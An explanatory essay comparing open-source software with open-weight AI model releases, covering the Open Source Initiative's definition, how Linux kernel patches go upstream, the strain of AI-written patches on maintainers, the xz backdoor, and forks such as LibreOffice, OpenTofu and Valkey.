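# Upstream contribution and forking in open-source software and in open model weights

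## What a software project hands over and what a model release hands over

Developers of open-source software publish its source code, the readable text of the program, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute it. People who improve the program often send their changes back to the original project, called upstream, and if the maintainers accept them, everyone who downloads the next version gets them. People who dislike the project's direction can copy the code and develop it independently as a new version, called a fork. The possibility of a fork restrains whoever controls the project, because users who are treated badly may leave for a rival version.

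AI developers have adopted the phrase "open source" for trained models that anyone can download, and many people who use the phrase expect upstream contribution and forking to follow. Whether they can depends first on what the developer hands over, and a model is rather different from a program.

### The software project

Programmers write source code, text in a language such as C or Python that other programmers can read. A compiler then translates it into instructions a machine can run, a step called the build. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) as its example in *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, because people wrote its source code, other people can read it, and anyone can reliably rebuild the working program from it.

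The code is in a public repository, which stores every past version and a record of who changed what. Maintainers decide what enters it. An outsider who wants a change writes a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove, and sends it to them. On sites such as GitHub, outsiders usually do this through a pull request. A maintainer can read ten changed lines in a program of a million and get a fair idea of what they will do. The licence grants permission in advance, so anyone can fork the project without asking.

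People shared code before open-source licences existed. Kelkar (2026) recounts in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* that in the early decades of computing, manufacturers often supplied source code with the machine because customers did much of their own programming. AT&T's Bell Labs licensed its Unix operating system to universities for $150 to $800, and the laboratories that took it began altering it for their own work.

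### The model release

A language model is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers in it, the weights (the field also says parameters). Nobody writes these numbers. The developer begins with random ones and runs training code, which shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or word-fragment, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. In its simplest form one step reads

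θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

where θₜ stands for all the weights at step t, gₜ for the slope of the error on the batch of text in use at that step, and η for a small step size. After n steps the weights come to

θₙ = θ₀ − η (g₀ + g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁).

Real training methods are more elaborate, but the finished file still holds a running total, and nobody can read the separate items from it.

For this first phase, pretraining, the developer collects, filters and mixes an enormous body of text, then trains the model on it. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on smaller, chosen material, such as example answers, pairs of answers with the better one marked, or tasks that a program can grade. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions but declines some of them.

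Most developers who "open" a model publish its final weights. For example, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announces the release of 816 billion weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with a model card (a document describing the model and its test results) and a custom licence that limits commercial use. The announcement points users to tools for tuning the model further, but it doesn't mention a release of the training data or the code that produced the weights.

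A few developers publish the whole process. The research institute Ai2 did so on 30 November 2026 with five small models, the largest of which has 2.7 billion weights. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* lists intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training), training code and evaluations, and Ai2 also opened the training data. Muse Spark Open is about three hundred times the size of the largest Olmicro model, so the two differ greatly in capability as well as in openness.

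| | Open-weight release | Fully open release |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes |
| Code to run the model | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Usually no | Yes |
| Code for filtering data and training | Usually no, or in part | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Rarely | Often |
| Licence | Varies; sometimes custom, with limits on use | Usually a standard open-source licence |

### Which part of a model is its source?

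The GNU General Public License, the best-known free-software licence, defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it", as quoted by All Things Open. Software developers use this definition to test whether a publisher has really handed over the source. Publishers who comply in name only fail the test. JavaScript, for instance, often reaches the browser "minified", condensed into a string that runs perfectly well but that no programmer would choose to edit. Debian, a volunteer project that assembles a free operating system, requires the unminified version.

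An ordinary program nearly always has one preferred form for making modifications, but for a model the preferred form depends on the modification. Somebody who wants a model to write in a different style takes the weights and trains them a little further, and has no good reason to start again from raw text. Somebody who wants to know how the model would behave had it never seen Reddit needs the data and the training code, because no one can remove Reddit's influence from the trained weights. Zacchiroli (2025), a computer scientist writing on a Debian mailing list, suggested that models may be the first artefacts with several "source codes", which different users prefer for different purposes.

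The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that the training data is the source code, since it is "how the model gets programmed". The Open Source Initiative disagrees. It says that models acquire their abilities during training in ways their own creators struggle to reproduce, and that practitioners do not necessarily go back to the data to change a trained model.

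Another contributor to the Debian thread (2025) granted that weights are enough for some modifications but objected that source code has other uses, such as letting people see how something was made. If a company trained a model to speak well of its own products, outsiders with the data could at least search it for evidence, while those with only the weights would have a much harder reverse-engineering problem. Goodfire's work on a model with public data offers some evidence for this. Using post-training material that Ai2 had published, the company traced unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes.

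Debian never settled the matter. Mo Zhou proposed in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) that a model without its original training data or program should not count as free software and so could not enter the main part of the Debian archive. Eight developers seconded the proposal, but Zhou withdrew it. Some participants were still asking whether weights are software at all. In *Back to basics*, jzb (2025), an editor at the Linux news site LWN, thought weights were at least unlike an audio file, because people use them to accomplish a task.

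The way developers change their own models is probably the best guide to what a model release hands over. A developer can post-train the existing weights to repair a model it has already released, or change the data and code and pretrain again to build the next generation. An open-weight release gives outsiders the weights but not the data and code. They can post-train the model too, but usually without the developer's post-training data.

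### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative gave its own answer in October 2024. Under its definition an open-source AI system is one that anyone may use for any purpose, study, modify and share, with or without changes. To make those freedoms real the developer must supply the preferred form for modification, which for machine learning has these parts:

- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings;
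- the complete code used to process the data and to train and run the system;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Data information does not have to include all the data. A developer must share whatever data it legally can, and say where to find material that is public or for sale. It must describe data it cannot share, such as patient records, closely enough that a hospital could assemble a matching set of its own. A model can therefore meet the definition without being fully open in the sense of the table above.

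That concession drew most of the anger. Schneier complained that it permits secret training data. Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, objected in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024). The Initiative answered that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude it from fields like medicine. It also said that its rule preserves forking, because a third party with the code and the data information could drop the unshareable data and train a new system on public data alone. That is true, but the third party would have to pay for the training.

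Even the lenient version of the definition excludes most well-known models. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms, or both.

### How much developers disclose

Little has improved since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe that the Initiative's definition requires. Most of the prominent releases, which are the ones most people build on, include only the weights, but there are more open models. Mozilla's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code, and Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*,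 names Ai2's Olmo and Nvidia's Nemotron as properly open.

Download figures over a longer period also show a shift away from models with open training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers the 200 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in each week from June 2020 to August 2025, a total of 2,875 models that account for about half of all downloads. Trained annotators recorded what each developer had said about its training data. Up to 2022, 79.3% of downloads went to models whose training data was disclosed and available. That share fell to 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and 39% in 2025. Over the same period, the share going to models with no disclosure rose from 9.8% to 43.1%.

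Part of this fall reflects a change in what people download. The popular models of 2021 were mostly small ones for classifying and searching text, and large generative models have since replaced many of them, so the numbers do not show that any particular developer became more secretive. The share of downloads that would meet the Initiative's full definition is probably lower than these numbers, because Longpre and colleagues treat disclosed data as the mark of a truly open-source model, whereas the Initiative also asks for the complete training code.

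The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that, in practice, decisions made upstream become the defaults downstream.

### Meta's analogy and the reply to it

Do open weights nevertheless bring what open source brought? Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2024 that they would. His precedent was Linux, which started out against closed versions of Unix and eventually outperformed and replaced many of them. Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, would follow the same path past its proprietary rivals. Zuckerberg added that open models would be safer than closed ones, again by analogy with software, where many people inspect the code and report what they find. (Meta has since put out a closed model, as *Life After Llama* reported, and then returned to open weights, as Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported.)

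Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), an engineer and two law professors, published the fullest reply that October in *Open-Access AI*. They argue that open weights allow neither pull requests nor true forks, and that Linux owed its success to a way of working that depends on both. They call Llama "open-access" rather than open source. Some of their complaints are about the licence, which barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model without Meta's permission. Meta could fix most of those by rewriting the licence, but they regard the missing training data as the serious defect.

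Nobel and colleagues use Intel and AMD's work on Linux as their example of a pull request. Both chipmakers maintain the parts of the kernel that support their own hardware and regularly send in improvements, which everybody else gets for free. To do the same for a model, a contributor would have to predict how a proposed change would affect the model's behaviour. Nobel and colleagues think nobody can do that with confidence without understanding the training data and experimenting on it. They see a similar problem with faults. Outsiders may notice that a model overuses "delve" and guess that the habit came from Nigerian English in the training set, but they cannot check. Users who find a deeper flaw may have to ask the original developer to fix it, much as they would with a proprietary product.

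Nobel and colleagues use Apple as their example of a fork. Apple built Darwin, the system underneath macOS, out of community code, and could take that code in its own direction because it had the source as well as the compiled programs. In their view, even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into something like Llama 3. Fine-tuning adjusts a model within limits already set by its architecture and original data, while a fork needs control over both. Training is also a lossy compression of the data, so nobody can work backwards from the weights to learn exactly what went into the model and how it was trained. Nobel and colleagues conclude that Meta has a monopoly on Llama's successors as long as it keeps the data to itself.

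They acknowledge that people can fine-tune open weights, build products on them without depending on another company's servers, and probe them for weaknesses. But they add that anyone who makes even a small change has to redo it when the developer releases a better model, because the change does not carry over.

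## How a patch travels upstream in software

Nobel and colleagues object that open weights allow no pull requests. In software, a pull request is only the visible part of a long procedure, and the Linux kernel's is the best documented. Kernel developers still email their patches to public lists instead of submitting them through a website, and anyone can use the archives to follow a change from the company that wrote it to a released version.

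### One change through the kernel

In June 2026 an engineer at the chipmaker Qualcomm mailed out a series of changes to the Linux kernel's clock drivers, the code that sets how fast the parts of a chip run. The changes were for Qualcomm's Shikra chip. OpenNET's *Changelog in Linux kernel 7.3* lists the series as version 5, dated 8 June.

A contributor starts from a copy of the kernel's code, edits it, and has Git, the program that keeps the project's history, produce a diff. The diff can be tiny. In October 2026 developers repaired the code for iSCSI, a way of using disks over a network. The remote machine sends back a number to show which command it is answering, and the kernel had checked only that the number was not too large. As Kernel Dispatch's *Linux 7.3 lands with storage, scheduler, and perf fixes* (2026) explains, a negative number made the kernel read memory lying before its list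 of commands. In simplified form the repair looks like this:

```
-    if (tag >= max_tags)
+    if (tag < 0 || tag >= max_tags)
         return ERROR;
```

Git removes the line marked with a minus and adds the line marked with a plus. The contributor's message above the diff explains the fault and, where possible, names the earlier change that caused it. The message ends with a "Signed-off-by" line giving the contributor's name and email address. By adding this line, the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. Each maintainer who later passes the patch along adds their own "Signed-off-by" line.

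The contributor then mails the patch to the people and the mailing list responsible for that part of the kernel. Reviewers reply between the quoted lines of code, and if they find a problem, the contributor sends a new version. The Qualcomm engineer had already been through four versions. *More development statistics* reports that around 700 people join the discussion on the networking list per release. Even so, many patches get little recorded attention. *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026, LWN) reports that 54% of changes in that release carried a "Reviewed-by" tag and 9.4% a "Tested-by" tag. The maintainer who applies a patch normally reads it, so an untagged patch may still have been read, but there is no record of a second person checking it.

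While reviewers read the patches, automated services run by Intel and others take them from the mailing lists, build the kernel with them for many kinds of processor, and email back any errors. Some of these services also boot the kernel and run tests on it. Drivers are harder to test this way because the tests need the hardware, which the chipmaker has but the reviewers may not.

Once satisfied, the maintainer applies the patch to a separate copy of the kernel, called a subsystem tree. The Shikra changes went into a branch named "clk-for-7.3". Developers regularly combine all the subsystem trees into one called linux-next, which reveals conflicts between changes early. In February 2026, the day after the 6.19 release, Corbet (2026) reported in *Development statistics for 6.19* that just under 11,000 changes were waiting there.

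Linus Torvalds, who started Linux and still decides what enters the official version, then opens a merge window of about two weeks and pulls in the maintainers' branches. Weekly release candidates follow, during which developers are supposed to only fix problems. Some problems are found late. Igalia's *Linux 7.2 Released* (2026) describes a regression (something that used to work and no longer did) in a graphics change from Igalia, a consultancy, that was reported shortly before the 7.2 release in August 2026. Bootlin, another consultancy, mentions that developers had to revert some changes in the final week. Linux 7.3, which included the Shikra clocks, came out on 18 October, more than four months after the date on the engineer's fifth version.

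Most users run a version older than the newest release. When a patch fixes a bug, the maintainers of the stable versions copy it to the older releases they still support, which is called backporting. They generally insist that the fix enter the main kernel first, because otherwise the bug could return with the next upgrade. Most versions get support only briefly. Greg Kroah-Hartman ended the 7.1 series at 7.1.13 in September 2026 and told its users to move to 7.2. A few versions get support for years, and developers expect 7.4 to be one of them.

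### What makes a patch easy to accept

The procedure depends partly on patches being small. Corbet's totals for 7.0 average roughly 57 changed lines per patch, and a few very large patches raise that average. One developer working on AMD's graphics driver, for example, accounted for 8.4% of all the lines changed. Most patches are short enough to read in one sitting.

Maintainers can also test a single patch by building the kernel with and without it and comparing the two. This makes faults easier to locate. Suppose something worked in one release but fails in the next, with 14,251 changes in between. A developer builds the version halfway through the list, checks for the fault, and discards the half that cannot contain the cause. Each test halves what remains, so fourteen tests are enough, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. Once the developer finds the change, its sign-offs show whom to ask about it,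 and Git can usually apply the diff backwards to remove that change and leave the rest alone.

Two patches that are each harmless can fail in combination, and a change is hard to remove once later work builds on it. Even so, a reviewer can learn far more from a software patch than from a file of weights. Subtracting one version of a model from the next also produces a list of differences, but the list may run to billions of numbers, and no reviewer can tell from reading them what the new model will do.

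### Why companies give their work away

Intel and AMD compete in processors, yet each contributes code to the Linux kernel that the other may use, mainly because keeping code private costs money. Kernel developers often change the functions that parts of the kernel use to call one another, and whoever makes such a change is expected to update all the code in the official tree that relies on it. In Linux 7.0, for example, Kees Cook added a new way to request memory and converted thousands of places that had used the old one. The conversion included drivers in the tree, but a company that kept its driver private would have to convert it itself.

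The Linux Foundation (2026), an industry body that supports Linux and promotes open source, surveyed more than 500 IT leaders about such costs. Its *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* reports that the average organisation keeps 86 privately altered copies of open-source components, or "private forks", and spends about 60 hours on each per release cycle. CD Foundation's *Is Open Source Worth the Investment?* (2026) gives the total as 5,160 hours, or $258,000, which implies $50 an hour. The total varies widely with size, from 147 hours per cycle at organisations with fewer than 250 employees to 11,152 at those with more than 5,000. These numbers are best treated as rough estimates, because the Linux Foundation has an interest in the answer and managers' recollections are a weak measure of engineers' time.

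A simple comparison shows how the costs develop. Let c be the hours a company spends at each release to keep a private patch working, U the one-off effort of getting the patch accepted upstream, and m the hours it still spends per release afterwards, answering bug reports for instance. Over n releases the private patch costs c·n and the upstream patch costs U + m·n. The two are equal when

n = U / (c − m).

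As an illustration, take c = 60 from the survey and invented values of U = 200 and m = 10. Upstreaming then breaks even after four releases, or about nine months in the kernel.

| Releases | Keep the patch private (hours) | Send it upstream (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 210 |
| 4 | 240 | 240 |
| 10 | 600 | 300 |
| 27 (about five years) | 1,620 | 470 |

Maintainers may also refuse a patch, and the company then has to carry it privately. If they accept it with probability p, the break-even point moves to U / (p(c − m)). When p is one half, that is eight releases instead of four. A company that will stop selling a device within the year has little reason to submit a patch, and neither does one that moves to a new kernel only every few years, unless catching up then takes a lot of work. Some companies also keep a patch private because it gives them an advantage over competitors. Driver fixes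 seldom do, which is why they make up so much of what companies send upstream.

Upstreaming moves part of the maintenance to other people, who have to review the patch and keep it working. Some companies also pay employees to do a share of this work. For Linux 7.2, Bootlin's engineers contributed 193 changes and reviewed or merged 148 from others. Meta wrote 2.6% of the changes in 6.19, but its employees, as maintainers, signed off 11.8% of the patches that passed from an author to a maintainer, more than any other company's employees did. This work helps the project and gives the company influence over it. Contributing also appeals to vanity. *More development statistics* describes managers who were delighted to learn that some routine clean-up had put an employee in the top ten contributors.

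### Who does the work

The Linux kernel is growing quickly. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) gives the figures for the latest release in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*, and Corbet gives them for the two earlier releases.

| Release | Date | Changes | Developers | First-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.19 | February 2026 | 14,344 | 2,141 | 333 |
| 7.0 | April 2026 | 14,251 | 2,362 | 489 |
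| 7.3 | October 2026 | 18,765 | 3,021 | 807 |

Torvalds merged 19,671 changes into Linux 7.4 during its merge window, up from the previous record of 16,267 for 7.3 (Rudra, 2026, *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge*).

No single company dominates kernel development. Corbet traced the changes in 7.0 to 225 employers, led by Intel with 10.8%, Google with 7.5%, AMD with 6.6%, Red Hat with 6.5% and Qualcomm with 5.6%. Together these five wrote 37% of the changes. Developers known to be working for no employer wrote only 4.2%, though Corbet could not establish who employed the developers behind another 11.7%. Volunteers are therefore a small part of the kernel's workforce, and development could continue if any one of the large companies left.

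Newcomers often do not stay. Corbet found that of the 5,424 people who first contributed between early 2019 and mid-2022, 36% contributed to only one release and 32% contributed to at least four. Just under 20% were still contributing in 2025.

The authority to accept patches is much more concentrated than their authorship. In Linux 6.19, five maintainers supplied about a quarter of the sign-offs on other people's patches. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, alone supplied 7.5%.

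The Linux kernel is unusually well staffed. Most open-source projects have meagre resources, including many that large companies rely on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. In 2022, a census of widely used packages by Harvard researchers and the Linux Foundation found that 136 developers had written more than 80% of the code added to the top fifty. Anyone may send a patch to such a project, but there may be only one person to read it, working unpaid in the evenings. Using Linux as the standard when comparing open models with open-source software therefore means comparing them with an exceptional case.

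### When patches are cheap and reviewers are not

Since 2025, language models have made patches much easier to write. LWN's *Leading items* (2025) reported that leading kernel maintainers debated at their summit that year what role, if any, the tools should have. Torvalds attributes the record size of the 7.4 merge window mainly to AI tools, counting both bug fixes and patches that the tools suggested, although developers often end up rewriting the suggestions. He thinks the expectation of long-term support for 7.4 may also have played a minor part.

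Maintainers have to read every patch submitted. Kicinski estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 networking changes merged for new development in the 7.3 cycle "seem like AI-driven low-priority fixes, cleanups and clarifications". That count excludes patches that were not merged. "We are completely overwhelmed, of course," Kicinski wrote. The networking maintainers use several frontier models to help them review, but Kicinski cautioned that "the LLMs can only do so much", Vaughan-Nichols reports.

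Security reports show a similar mixture. The number of catalogued vulnerabilities that developers fix per release has risen from roughly 500 to more than 1,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. This is mostly because people with AI tools now search parts of the code that others rarely examine. Some of the finds are real, including several that Intel's security staff confirmed. Many others are trivial, and some are hallucinations that a maintainer must still spend time ruling out.

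In November 2026 Lorenzo Stoakes stopped reviewing several parts of the kernel's memory management. Stoakes estimated that poor AI-written patches made up about half of submissions, according to Goodtech's *Noyau Linux*. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes the complaint that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much". But Torvalds thought that month that the surge in AI-written submissions might be settling, because AI-written fixes had begun to outnumber AI-written bug reports in one part of the kernel.

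The rules on AI-generated patches are also still changing. The kernel's staging area, which holds code not yet up to standard, now rejects them, as Linux Magazine's *NEWS* (2026) reported. Elsewhere in the kernel, maintainers decided in October 2026 that contributors no longer have to declare their use of AI, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). The declarations had never been reliable. Only 31 changes in kernel 7.0 carried the tag for AI assistance, and Corbet thought that many contributors were leaving it off. By 7.2, about 5% of changes carried the tag, as OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reported from LWN's count. The sign-off still names a person who is responsible for the code, even if AI wrote it.

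In the comparison above, AI has reduced U for the contributor but has helped the maintainer much less. The effort of preparing a patch used to act as a filter, because few people would spend a week on a change they did not understand or need. Any system that invited the public to improve a model's weights would face the same difficulty, and its reviewers would have no readable diff.

### The xz backdoor

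Overload can also become a security problem. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools whose library, liblzma, comes with nearly every version of Linux. For years Lasse Collin maintained it alone and unpaid. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. During 2022 other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that progress was too slow and pressed Collin to share control. Nobody has since matched those accounts to real people. Collin had told the list that health problems limited the time available for the project, and gradually shared control. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

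In February 2024 Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 containing a backdoor. The harmful code was hidden in files that looked like test data. A compression program needs damaged and oddly compressed files for its tests, so nobody expected these to be readable. The script that unpacked the code was not in the public repository, only in the packaged release, which most Linux distributions download and build from. During the build, the script inserted the hidden code into the liblzma library. If a system's SSH server, which handles remote logins, loaded that library, anyone with a particular secret key could run commands on the system without a password.

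Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft with no role in xz, noticed in March that logins to a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to liblzma, worked out much of what the code did, and published the findings on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, but not their stable releases. Distributions returned to earlier versions of the library within days.

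Some people took the episode as a success for open source, since a stranger had found the backdoor using only public code and ordinary tools. Others said this was lucky, because Freund might never have looked if the backdoor had run faster. The second group has the stronger case on prevention. Jia Tan had a name, an email address and a two-year record of good work, but none of it established who was behind the account. Review also failed, because the attack was in files that a person cannot read. The weights in a model release are also unreadable in this way. The repair is better evidence for openness than the discovery. The repository recorded which changes came from Jia Tan, so Collin and others could review them one at a time, and in May 2024 Collin released version 5.6.2 without the backdoor.

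## How forks hold a software steward to account

Lasse Collin could repair xz because he still controlled the project and wanted to fix it. When people lose confidence in whoever is in charge, their remedy is to fork the project and run it themselves, since reviewing patches does not help them.

### Three things called a fork

Most forks on GitHub are working copies. Someone who wants to send a patch presses "Fork" to make a public copy of the repository under their own account, edits the copy, and opens a pull request. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, call these social forks. Earlier researchers had found that about half of these forks are never used to send code back, and some people fork a project only to bookmark it.

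The word "fork" used to mean something more drastic, a rival continuation of a project. DeVault (2019) recalls in *What is a fork, really, and how GitHub changed its meaning* that part of a project's community would rename the software, commit to maintaining it independently, and urge everyone else to join them. DeVault's example is libav, which split from the video library FFmpeg. In *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, Robles and González-Barahona (2012) count a project as a fork only if it has a new name, a copy of the code, its own infrastructure (such as a website and mailing lists) and a separate community of developers.

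A friendly variant lies between the two. Its developers maintain a version for a purpose the original does not serve, and do not want to replace the original. One developer described such a project to Zhou and colleagues as a "light version" for different users. Another had made more than 1,500 changes that were not in the original, but still would not call the project independent because it relied on the original's improvements.

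Forks used as working copies help a steward, and friendly variants do little harm. A rival continuation can take the project away from its steward, and this is the kind of fork people mean when they say the right to fork restrains a steward.

### Leaving with the whole product

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). In a passage that Cato Unbound quotes, he says that voice is more likely to work when it is backed by the threat of exit.

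Someone unhappy with a proprietary word processor has to give it up, buy another and convert their files. An open-source licence lets people who are unhappy with a program's steward leave together and take the program with them as a fork. If contributors move to the fork, users follow, and distributors such as Debian, which decide what most Linux users install, replace the original with it, the steward may be left with little more than the name.

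In the chapter *Social and Political Infrastructure* of his handbook on running open-source projects, Karl Fogel imagines a ruler whose subjects could copy the entire territory and move to the copy. Such a ruler would govern more carefully than one whose subjects had to stay. Fogel thinks the possibility of a fork matters much more than actual forks, which are rare because they are bad for nearly everyone. Forks divide the developers and duplicate the work, so people become more willing to compromise as a fork becomes more likely.

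The steward's side of this can be put as a simple inequality. Suppose an unpopular decision would earn the steward G, a fork would cost it L in lost work and customers, and the probability of a fork is p. The decision pays if

G > pL.

If a steward would gain $10 million from a disputed change and a fork would cost it $30 million, it should go ahead only if it thinks the chance of a fork is below one in three. That chance depends on whether the opponents have the people and money to carry on alone. The loss depends on how much of the project's labour and revenue would leave with them, which can be all of it. In 2004 the steward of XFree86, the software behind graphical displays on Linux, adopted a licence that conflicted with the GPL. Developers and companies moved to a fork called X.Org, and the XFree86 core team soon disbanded.

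Researchers can't easily measure how often the threat of a fork works, because when it does there is no fork to study. Some developers told Zhou and colleagues that it had worked. One had opened issues and pull requests on a project and heard nothing for two months, until a fork of the project began to attract interest. A maintainer described answering issues promptly and trying to accept pull requests so that people would have less need to fork. This evidence is thin, since only 18 of the 242 people invited agreed to an interview, and most of those 18 owned forks that were still active.

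Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, is a clearer case. Contributors unhappy with Joyent, the company that controlled it, started a fork called io.js in late 2014. Within a year, Node.js had moved to an independent foundation and the two projects had merged.

### OpenOffice and LibreOffice

In January 2010 Oracle bought Sun Microsystems and with it OpenOffice.org, a free office suite. Outside developers were already unhappy that Sun required contributors to give it joint ownership of their code and was slow to accept patches. Novell and others were maintaining their own patched version. The developers had little hope that things would improve under Oracle.

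On 28 September 2010, leading contributors to OpenOffice.org announced the Document Foundation and a fork called LibreOffice. They invited Oracle to join and to donate the OpenOffice.org name. Oracle refused, and asked community council members who had joined the foundation to resign from the council. Novell and Red Hat employed many of the developers who moved, and Google and Canonical also supported the effort. A public appeal took about a week to raise the €50,000 of capital that the foundation needed. The main Linux distributions switched to LibreOffice within months.

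Oracle stopped selling its commercial version of OpenOffice.org in April 2011 and gave the code to the Apache Software Foundation in June. Apache OpenOffice has published little except maintenance releases since 2014. The LibreOffice fork gave users a well-maintained office suite that Oracle could not take away, but it did not reform Oracle, which never reconciled with the people who left.

### Three forks over licences

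Companies have provoked most of the prominent forks since then by changing a licence. A company writes a program, publishes it as open source and sells services around it. A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services then runs the program for its own customers and keeps the revenue. The company responds by releasing new versions under a licence that still lets people read and use the code but restricts competing services. *Freeriding and Rebellion* (Foster and Germonprez, 2026) studied three such cases and found that companies used accusations of freeriding to justify changing the rules unilaterally.

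A company can relicense a project only if it has the legal right to relicense other people's contributions to it. Many companies secure that right through a contributor licence agreement, which outsiders must sign before the company accepts their patches. Linux has no such agreement and its contributors keep their copyright, so relicensing the kernel would require the consent of thousands of people.

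The new licence applies only to later versions. The last open version stays open, and a fork can start from there.

| Project | Licence change | Fork | Main developers of the fork | Licence of the original since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | February 2021 | OpenSearch, April 2021 | Amazon | Open-source option added, August 2024 |
| Terraform | August 2023 | OpenTofu, September 2023 | Companies selling services around Terraform | Still restricted in 2026 |
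| Redis | March 2024 | Valkey, March 2024 | Former Redis contributors at several companies | Open-source option added, May 2025 |

Each fork came faster than the last. OpenSearch took 68 days, OpenTofu 26 and Valkey eight, based on the dates in Foster's slides, *Power Dynamics Rug Pulls Other Impact on Sustainability* (2025).

Elasticsearch is a search engine that companies build into their own products. Its owner, Elastic, announced a licence change under the title "Doubling Down on Open" and blamed Amazon for profiting from the software without collaborating. One of the two new licences, the Server Side Public License, requires anyone who sells the program as a service to publish the code of everything they use to run that service, a condition no large cloud provider would accept. Amazon forked version 7.10.2 and paid for nearly all of the early work on the fork.

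Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, compared who wrote the code before and after each license change. Elastic's employees wrote 96% of the lines added to Elasticsearch in both the year before the change and the year after, so the company had few outside contributors to lose. Nine people who had contributed to Elasticsearch in the year before the change went on to contribute to OpenSearch, and five of them worked for Amazon. Amazon's regular contributors wrote 80% of the lines added to the fork in its first year, but 63% in the year before September 2024, when Amazon handed OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation.

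Terraform lets engineers describe servers and networks in text files and then sets them up automatically. On 10 August 2023 its owner, HashiCorp, announced that future releases of Terraform and seven other products would move to the Business Source License. Voss writes in *The Terms You Did Not Sign* that HashiCorp did not consult users first. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals signed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse the decision, and when it would not, they forked Terraform. The Linux Foundation (2023) adopted the fork that September.

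None of the fork's regular contributors had worked on Terraform before. Foster found 31 people at 11 organisations who made at least five changes in the first year. Spacelift, which sells a service for managing Terraform, wrote 55% of the added lines, and two similar companies, Env0 and Scalr, wrote much of the rest. A stable version took four months, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenTofu Announces General Availability* (2024). By then, one feature under discussion was encryption of the file where the program records what it has built. A user had earlier tried to get this feature into Terraform.

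HashiCorp kept the new licence despite the fork. In April 2024 it sent OpenTofu a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of copying code released under that licence, according to the encyclopedia article *OpenTofu*. OpenTofu denied the accusation. Later that month IBM agreed to buy HashiCorp for $6.4 billion, and completed the purchase in February 2025. *OpenTofu vs Terraform* (Chizhik, 2026) still described two products under different licences in June 2026. Spacelift's *Terraform License Change (BUSL/BSL)* confirms that every Terraform release since 1.6.0 has used the Business Source License. It adds that companies may run Terraform on their own infrastructure, and that the restriction affects only those that sell it in competition with IBM.

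Most customers had little reason to leave. While HashiCorp's sale to IBM was pending, the industry analyst Andi Mann told TechTarget that some smaller, open-source-minded firms had adopted OpenTofu, but that the "predicted tsunami" of large businesses had not come. Terraform's development did not suffer either, because outsiders had contributed little to it. Before the license change, only two outsiders had made five or more contributions in a year, and together they had changed just over a hundred lines.

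Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory for speed, had many more outside contributions to lose. In 2018 the company behind it promised to always keep the project under its permissive BSD licence. In the year before the company broke that promise, twelve regular contributors from other companies made 319 changes, while six Redis employees made 164. The employees added more lines, mostly in a few very large changes. In the six months after, no outsider made more than three changes.

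Most of these contributors went to Valkey. Foster counted 29 regular contributors from ten companies in its first six months, including Amazon, Huawei, Ericsson and Google, and 18 of the 29 had worked on Redis. Users could switch without much trouble because, as Voss points out, Valkey uses the same protocol as Redis and loads the same data files, so programs that used one could connect to the other unaltered. OpenTofu likewise reads Terraform's files and works with its plugins. Voss thinks these narrow, stable interfaces explain the two forks' success better than the licences do, since licences also permit many forks that fail unnoticed.

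### Did the forks bring the licences back?

Elastic added the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) as an option for Elasticsearch on 29 August 2024, and Redis did the same on 1 May 2025. The AGPL is an open-source licence, so ordinary users regained the freedoms they had lost. Unlike the original licences, however, it requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish the modifications, so cloud providers did not regain their earlier terms.

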